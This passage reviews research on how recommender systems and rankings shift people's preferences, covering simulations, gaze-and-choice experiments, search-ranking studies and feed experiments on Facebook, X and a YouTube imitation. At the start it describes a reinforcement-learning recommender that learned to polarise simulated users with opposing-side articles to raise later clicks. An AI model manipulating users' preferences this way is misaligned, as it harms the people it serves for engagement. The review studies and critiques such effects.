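*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems explicitly trained to maximize long-term reward. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high total reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean that a system learns to raise this total by changing users' opinions. They test for it by comparing the system with a hypothetical copy trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. The test doesn't depend on any claim about what the system intends.

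Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each time a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

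The system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences didn't respond to recommendations, and the system showed that user centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users the system hadn't encountered in training.

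The tampering gained very little. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful strategy even though a nearly harmless one was available. One could equally conclude that, at least in this setting, a company could forbid tampering and lose little.

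They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, though in the simulation all of these are only probabilities of clicking. A real reader may click on more left-wing articles without changing her mind about anything or intending to vote or campaign differently. The simulation shows that a learning system can discover such a strategy if people respond according to the rule.

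### Do deployed systems plan ahead?

Many feeds don't optimise over long periods. X's published formula, for example, has no term for what a viewer will want next month. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders have traditionally optimised for the short term, but that long-term optimisation is a growing trend.

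*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method for increasing long-term engagement, used on a live platform. Optimising directly for retention (whether people keep coming back) is difficult, partly because their interests change and fixed proxies for it go out of date. The method instead rewards the ranking model for engagement that follows from a recommendation. In a long-running A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups of users, it significantly increased both engagement and retention. Retention may have risen because people liked the service better, or because their tastes had moved toward what it offered.

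Short-sighted systems can also change people without planning to. If the user's preference for topic B had started at 0.55 instead of 0.3, the short-sighted system would have chosen that topic immediately and raised the preference to 0.9. Removing the incentive to shift preferences makes some shifts less likely, but the user's preferences may still change.

### Penalising shifts in preference

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. A model trained on past records of what people saw and chose learns how their preferences tend to change. The company can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender, and penalise that recommender during training for causing shifts outside a range considered safe.

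The penalty scores each chosen item by the user's preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. A system that has shifted her preferences far from the initial and natural ones scores badly on both.

To test this, they simulated users whose tastes start out similar and gradually move toward whatever they expect to see more of. They made some tastes more predictable than others, so a far-sighted system could gain by moving people toward those. Average scores, with full knowledge of how the users change, were:

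| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Far-sighted | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement and drove users toward one set of tastes, which they would have valued little at the start. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to the far-sighted system kept users much closer to both reference points but lowered its engagement by about 30%. The paper calls the loss slight, though few companies would agree. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted system, the loss was about 8%.

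The method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on simulated choices from their learned model. The penalised system scored a total of 15.5, compared with 3.4 for the unpenalised one. But they designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Nobody can check the estimates against real people's true preferences, because only their choices are visible.

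### What to compare a shift with

A penalty also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. In the ten-round example, suppose the system scores each showing by adding the user's current interest to her initial interest. Topic B then scores 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9 and topic A scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0, so A wins. The result changes if the system replaces her initial interest with the interest she would have developed under random recommendations. Random recommendations would show B about half the time, so her interest in B would grow anyway, and ten showings of B would be worth about 5.2 by that standard. B then wins with 6.9 + 5.2 = 12.1 to A's 10.0.

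Both baselines have faults. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline would penalise a system for introducing someone to music she comes to love, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that keeps preferences static. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who takes up politics of her own accord and gets poor recommendations because the system relies on an outdated model of her. A random recommender avoids that problem, but no one lives with random recommendations, so it is odd to call the result natural. Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender as a substitute for an ideal they cannot observe, in which a person could see and take in all the available content and direct how her own preferences develop.

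*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It measures the shift against a reference policy, which in some contexts could mean minimal intervention. A chronological feed is the obvious candidate for social media, but it wouldn't show what users would have wanted if no system had ever influenced them. It gives the most space to the people who post most often, and users may have found many of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

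## Experiments on how attention and order affect choice

Simulated users come to prefer whatever a system shows them because a programmer wrote that rule. With real people, researchers have to test whether choices change when someone looks at an item for longer, finds it at the top of a list or sees that others have chosen it. Experiments with snacks, hotels, songs and political candidates have found effects that vary widely in size.

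### How looking at something adds to its appeal

A shopper choosing between two snacks usually looks back and forth before taking one. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed a model of this process, now known as the attentional drift-diffusion model. In the model, the brain keeps a running score of how the two items compare. The score starts at zero and moves a little every millisecond, partly at random. The shopper takes the left item if the score reaches +1 and the right one if it reaches −1.

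Apart from the random part, the movement depends on where she is looking:

- While she looks left, the score moves toward the left item by d × (left value − θ × right value).
- While she looks right, it moves toward the right item by d × (right value − θ × left value).

The constant d sets the speed. The factor θ (theta), between 0 and 1, discounts the item she is not looking at. If θ is 1, her gaze makes no difference, and if it is 0, she ignores whatever she is not looking at.

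Suppose Maya values a cereal bar at 5 and a packet of crisps at 6, and θ is 0.3. The score moves toward the bar at a rate of 5 − (0.3 × 6) = 3.2 while she looks at the bar, and toward the crisps at 6 − (0.3 × 5) = 4.5 while she looks at the crisps. If she divides her time equally, she is more likely to choose the crisps. If she spends a share g of her time looking at the bar, the score moves toward the bar on average when 3.2g exceeds 4.5(1 − g), which means g must be above about 58%. If she looks at the bar for six seconds out of ten, she is therefore somewhat more likely to choose it than the crisps, even though she values the crisps more.

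The required share rises quickly as the two values move apart:

| Value of the other item | Gaze needed by an item worth 5, if θ = 0.3 | If θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58% | 64% |
| 7 | 65% | 76% |
| 9 | 77% | 95% |

With θ at 0.3, an item worth 2 could never overtake one worth 9, because the score would drift toward the more valuable item even while she looked at the other.

Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 students who had not eaten for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. They knew they would eat one of the snacks they chose. A θ of 0.3 fitted the pooled data best. Separate fits for each student gave an average θ of 0.52, with 35 of the 39 below 1. Students picked the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time. Those who tended to look left first also tended to choose the left item.

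People may look longer at things because they already prefer them. The students' first glance was no more likely to land on the better snack, which counts against that explanation, but Krajbich and colleagues say that their data alone cannot show that gaze causes choice. The effect of gaze seems to depend on the person's goal. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes experiments in which some participants had to pick the item they liked less. Looking at an item then made them more likely to pick it as the one they liked less, so attention had strengthened the evidence relevant to their goal.

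Whoever lays out a screen has some control over g. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combines 122 measurements of eye movements during decisions and finds that visual factors, such as an option's position and size, guide gaze about as much as people's preferences do, or more.

### Trying to change choices through gaze

To show that attention affects choice, an experimenter has to change where people look and see whether this changes what they choose. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) combined 18 articles that did this. People chose the option that had received the extra attention 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the effect depended partly on the method. The 2022 journal version describes the evidence as "mixed and highly contended".

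In the best-known experiment of this kind, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015, *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*) let participants look where they liked and controlled only when they had to answer moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer had secretly picked one at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the answers vanished and the participant had to choose. The 20 participants chose the target in 58.2% of trials. In a repeat with 21 new participants, who could answer early, the figure was 55.4%.

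The psychologists Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley repeated the procedure in 2018 and found a bias in some simple perceptual judgements but none in moral ones. They thought the apparent bias in moral judgements came from excluding some trials. A trial timed out if the participant did not look at both answers for long enough within three seconds, and the main analysis left out timed-out trials. Someone convinced that murder is never justifiable may barely glance at the other answer. Her trial then times out if that answer is the target, but counts if her own answer is. The remaining trials would favour the target even if the interruption had no effect. When Newell and Le Pelley included the timed-out trials, the bias in moral judgements disappeared. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that the bias in their own data remained when they ran the same check.

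In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) tried to settle the matter. (Spivey had worked on the original study.) They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had held firmer views, so they picked 36 moral questions on which a pilot group had split almost evenly. Their 56 students chose the target 62.7% of the time when timed-out trials were excluded, but only 52.3% when they were included. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from excluding those trials. The remaining 2.3 percentage points above chance were statistically significant on one test and narrowly missed significance on a stricter one. The 52.3% figure is close to the meta-analysis's 53.3%, so a well-timed interruption may tip an evenly balanced answer about once in forty times. None of these experiments asked participants the next day whether they still agreed with their choices.

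### Hotels in random order

A feed or a shop decides the order of its lists, though it usually cannot time its prompts to a person's gaze. The effect of order is hard to measure because companies put the items they expect people to want at the top, and those items would probably sell well in any position. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) avoids this problem by using data from the travel site Expedia, which showed some customers hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months, about a third of them randomly ordered.

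A hotel randomly placed in the top five was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than one placed 21st or lower. This is a large difference, since the average hotel on a random list had only about a 4% chance of getting a click. But among hotels that people had clicked on, position made no detectable difference to whether they booked. Under Expedia's usual ranking, higher hotels also got more bookings per click, presumably because they suited people better. A researcher with data from only the usual ranking would have mistaken some of the effect of quality for an effect of position.

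Hotels placed higher on the random lists still sold more overall, because people rarely book a hotel without looking at it. Order acted mainly at the start of the influence chain, by affecting which hotels people considered, and had little effect on how they judged them.

People might also click on the top hotels because they assume the site puts the best ones there. Ursu tested this using advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia often inserted at fixed places in the list. Such an advertisement pushes the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels. Hotels that moved down got fewer clicks, which suggests that the effort of scrolling and reading also reduces clicks. The published study, Ursu (2018), puts the average cost of moving down one position at $1.92. Earlier estimates, from data without random order, ran as high as $35.

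Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and a disproportionate number of them ended in a booking. People who clicked on a low-ranked hotel may have liked it unusually well, which could hide a small effect of position on the final choice. Nearly everyone in the data was presumably already planning a trip. The order of the list helped determine where they stayed, but the study doesn't show that a list can make someone decide to travel.

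### Search results and undecided voters

Search rankings may affect political opinions as well as hotel bookings. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and concluded that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

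*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), a later replication, shows how the method works. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015, and said which they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real web pages, half favouring each man. Some participants saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, others saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Afterwards, participants said again how they would vote. Of the 3,600 participants, 1,200 received no warning about bias. Among those in this group who saw biased rankings, the number choosing the candidate favoured by their rankings rose by 39.0%.

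This percentage is easy to misread because it measures the increase in the candidate's supporters relative to the number he had before the search. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) gives the counts for a similar experiment on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Of 246 people who saw biased results, 124 chose the favoured view beforehand and 155 afterwards. The 31 additional supporters are a 25.0% increase, but only 12.6% of the whole group. The same paper reports increases of 30.9% for a question about fracking and 17.8% for one about whether people are born gay. The first two experiments date from March 2016, and all three excluded anyone who had strong beliefs about the topic.

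Warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. Epstein and colleagues showed another 1,200 people a banner stating which candidate the ranking favoured, and the increase fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. For the last 1,200, they also labelled each result with the candidate it supported, and the increase fell to 13.8%. People who saw these labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Alternating the results worked better than either warning. Without a warning, only about 8% of participants wrote anything suggesting they had noticed the bias, and these people moved further toward the favoured candidate than the rest.

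Epstein took part in all of these studies. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran an independent test, reported in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed people with mild views on five debated topics a balanced set of results, in an order that was more biased for some people than for others. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to move toward the majority view among the results they had examined. If so, a biased ranking changes opinions when it leads people to read mostly one side, and has little effect on those who read both. Similarly, a hotel's position affected whether Expedia's customers opened it, but not whether they booked it once they had.

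A search engine can also choose for its users by showing one answer above the list of results, as AI assistants now routinely do. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt the position given in this answer on topics like school uniforms. They also used the answer's way of weighing the question in their own arguments.

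Researchers know less about repeated exposure. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that seeing similarly biased content several times produces larger and larger shifts. But in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), where people ran three searches in a row on a debated topic, most of their attitude change came with the first search.

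### Choices close to a tie

Experimenters in this field look for people who are nearly indifferent, since a small influence is easiest to detect in them. Krajbich and colleagues left out pairs of snacks with very different ratings, Falandays and Spivey wanted evenly divided questions, and Epstein and Li excluded people with firm opinions. Near-indifference matters because, in the drift-diffusion model, a modest imbalance in gaze reverses the expected choice between items worth 5 and 6 but not between items worth 5 and 9.

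Someone with a settled intention is even further from these conditions. The woman who intends to visit her sister on Saturday has stopped comparing options, so a video about the seaside would first have to make her reconsider. None of these tasks measured how often that happens, and most did not measure intentions at all. About 86% of the participants in the Cameron and Miliband study were in the United States, so for most of them "voting" meant naming the foreign politician they preferred, without any plan to act on that preference.

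Field experiments on election campaigns come closer to testing people who have made up their minds, since many voters have already picked a side. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. Campaigns did sometimes persuade people when they contacted them long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect later faded. A search experiment would also pick up this kind of temporary effect if researchers questioned participants minutes after they finished reading.

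Epstein and Robertson point out that swaying only undecided voters can still matter in a close contest. In an invented example, 10% of voters are undecided, 80% of those look up the candidates online, and biased results change the choice of one in eight of those who do. That would move 1% of all votes from one candidate to the other and change the margin by two percentage points. This assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that nothing else the voters see counteracts it. It also assumes that a search engine is biased in this way, which only an audit of real results could establish.

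### Songs that other people liked

Many ranking systems also show how popular an item is. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of showing popularity in a 2006 experiment with 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so if only the songs' quality mattered, all eight should have ended with similar download rankings.

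Showing download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and it also made hits harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them in a grid. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who saw no counts. Among those who did, it came first in one group and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given group.

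In 2012, Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and separated the decision to listen from the decision to download. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. This matches what Ursu found for hotels, although here the songs were free and downloading one involved no commitment.

Salganik and Watts later inverted the charts, telling 12,207 new participants that the least popular songs were the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, as people tried the supposed hits and some downloaded them. But the very best songs climbed back over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, because the false chart led them to music they liked less and many chose to download nothing.

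### What the news puts on people's minds

Order and prominence can also affect which public problems people think about, an effect that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named agenda-setting in a 1972 study of Chapel Hill, North Carolina. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters which issues the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue got in the news that people there followed. The correlation was 0.967, but it was calculated from only a few broad issues, and editors may have been covering what voters already cared about.

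Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested the direction of the effect in 1982, in two small experiments with residents of New Haven, Connecticut. For six days, participants watched newscasts the researchers had secretly edited. Those who saw extra stories on a problem, such as weak national defences, generally came to think it more important. They also gave it more weight when judging the president's overall performance. A week of traffic videos might similarly change what Maya considers when making a judgement.

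Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a much larger experiment, published in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and, over five years, had groups of them publish articles on an agreed subject, such as immigration or jobs, in a randomly chosen week. Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by about 13,000 over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or roughly 9% of a normal week's. That is a large increase for a few small outlets to cause, and because the timing was random, it can't be explained by the outlets following a discussion already under way.

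This experiment measured the last step in the chain of influence, because a public post is an action, but it did not measure the steps in between. A count of posts cannot distinguish people who began to care about immigration that week from people who had always cared about it and now had an article to share.

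## Experiments that changed people's social media feeds

King, Schneer and White changed what news outlets published but not how Twitter ranked posts. Since 2020, several teams have changed the ranking itself for randomly chosen users, and their results seem at first to conflict. Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, but turning it on for X users made some of their opinions more conservative.

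### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's official observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's control over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

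Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to ranking. For three months, they gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left others with the usual algorithm. The sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, who had all agreed to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook each day than those who kept the algorithm. The study had attracted heavy users, so both groups spent more time there than the average American monthly user, 37% more with the chronological feed and 73% more with the algorithm. Those with the chronological feed also liked and commented less, and Iyer reports that they spent some of their time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

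The chronological feed also changed the mix of posts. On Facebook, political posts had made up 13.5% of what participants saw, and the chronological feed increased them by 15.2%. It increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% and cut uncivil posts by 43%. These are relative changes in small quantities. Uncivil posts made up about 3.2% of the feed, so a 43% cut removed between one and two posts in every hundred.

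None of this had a significant effect on people's views on political issues, their political knowledge, or their hostility toward the opposing party (affective polarisation). Guess and colleagues also expected the chronological feed to reduce political participation, but the two groups were equally likely to say they had voted.

In one of two related experiments run over the same months, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This more than halved the political news they saw and cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it did not significantly affect polarisation. Participants also knew less about the news, since reshares had brought them reliable reporting too.

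The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the common idea that "echo chambers" make people more extreme. The researchers moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics further down the feed. Among 23,377 users, such posts fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, and people clicked and commented on the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. The researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

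Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for this result. News and politics each made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from television and friends. Opinions are also hard to change in the middle of a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose only to reduce like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it could polarise people even if reducing it did not make them less polarised.

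### Meta's emergency measures

The comparison in the chronological-feed experiment depends on how the usual algorithm worked at the time. After the election, Meta temporarily changed it to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 such "break-glass" changes and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The changed algorithm may have been in use for roughly the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks.

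Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 59. Without the 24% reduction, it would have contained about 78, making the gap 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods don't match exactly. But it suggests that Facebook's ordinary algorithm filtered out misinformation less well than the experiment implied.

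Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the algorithm changed during the experiment and readers had no way of knowing. The debate has since expanded to include the terms on which companies give academics access. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two of the project's researchers, argues that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures and that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate.

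The measures' implications for the finding about attitudes are less clear. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that a leaked congressional memo describes 12 of the 63. Some reduced the reach of posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement to violence. If these were active during the experiment, participants with the usual algorithm saw a calmer feed than in an ordinary month. Replacing Facebook's everyday algorithm might then have removed more hostility, and perhaps had more effect on how people felt about their opponents, but the experiment cannot show whether it would have.

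### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess's participants had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Taking the algorithm away from them shows whether its influence wears off within a few months, but not whether it influenced them in the first place. To test that, researchers need people who have not been using the algorithm.

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The survey firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven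 weeks, from July to September 2023. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one.

There were therefore two experiments in one. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the other 3,759, they compared those who switched it off with those who left it on. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number on a political measure means a more conservative answer:

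| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Finding the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
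| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 people in 100. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, and the researchers scored how closely each person's choices matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. The average score was 37.8% among those who stayed on the chronological feed and 42.5% among those who switched the algorithm on. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who switched.

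The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Participants did not become noticeably more attached to a party or more hostile to the other one. People's party is often part of how they see themselves and changes slowly, whereas their opinion about a news story from last month may be weakly held.

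Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. A reversal would have moved the combined measure by about −0.12, but the estimated change was slightly above zero. A small sample cannot explain this, because this half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, and a language model sorted the posts by politics and type of author. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but the algorithm increased them by only one point, to 33.0%. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while news organisations' share fell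 from 26.7% to 11.3%. (Whether X's ranking favours one side in general is a question for audits of its feeds.)

People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow more of the accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists (an increase of 0.18 standard deviations). If they went back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

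Suppose Maya switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It shows her an angry but funny campaigner against cycle lanes, and she follows him. If she switches back a month later, she still sees his posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone she follows. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years may follow many accounts they found this way. Switching it off stops the algorithm from choosing new posts by strangers, but those accounts stay in the person's feed.

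This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. It would also limit what people can achieve by using a legal right to switch ranking off. But part of the explanation is untested. Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the first change caused the second. People might have followed conservative activists because they had already begun to agree with them. Also, no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. A study could test the explanation directly by having a random part of the group do this and removing the newly followed accounts for half of that part.

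The researchers also could not randomise which feed people had chosen before the study. Those on the chronological feed had changed the default setting. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who like to control what they see may react differently to an algorithm for reasons the survey did not measure. If so, some of the difference is due to who was in each group.

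In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among participants with the browser extension, which let the researchers check, 89% were on their assigned feed when it ran. The main estimates compare participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. Estimates for those who said they had complied were similar.

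The results come from one platform over one summer, about half a year after Elon Musk bought it and a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. X has changed its algorithm many times since, so the figures do not describe its current feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. He says the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most reactions, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative content, and that it could push people in another direction elsewhere. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, notes that the experiment included only people who already used X often, so it does not show how the algorithm affects new users.

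X is also more political than Facebook. About half the posts in the ranked feeds in Gauthier's study were political, compared with 13.5% in the Facebook study, although the two teams classified posts differently. An algorithm that ranks mostly non-political posts has fewer chances to change people's views on issues such as Ukraine.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one type of post. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

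The researchers also worked without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between parties. The system treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight, and then returned the feed in a new order. The whole process took about three seconds.

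The experiment ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers left every feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to others'. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and were chosen to match the reader's politics. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds. The researchers did not delete any posts, and co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University's news site that deleting posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

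The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to over 4 points. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that feelings between American partisans had taken about three years to cool by the same amount.

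The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported increases of similar size. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings toward the other party was still there a day later, but the researchers did not check whether it lasted longer.

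About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The reranking had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts, but the samples may have been too small to detect a drop in engagement that a company would care about.

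This experiment changed hostility toward the other party, while three months of a chronological feed on Facebook did not. One plausible reason is that the experiment removed more hostile posts. These made up 10.6% of participants' feeds on X, and the reranking removed about nine tenths of them, or nearly ten posts per hundred. On Facebook, the chronological feed removed between one and two uncivil posts per hundred and added posts from untrustworthy sources. The studies defined hostility differently, so the comparison is approximate. Piccardi and colleagues also left out people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, because the reranking would have changed little for them.

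Adding and removing hostile posts had effects of about the same size, even though participants in the removal experiment saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group and those in the other experiment saw only 23% more. If the estimates are accurate, adding a hostile post did more harm than removing one did good. That would fit Nyhan's warning that increases and decreases may not have equal and opposite effects, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

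### Recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

People worry more about what YouTube suggests watching next than about the order of posts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and real recommendations that they could alter. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

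In the first three, each participant watched an assigned video and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched for some people, while the suggestions were evenly split for others. A typical session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again afterwards.

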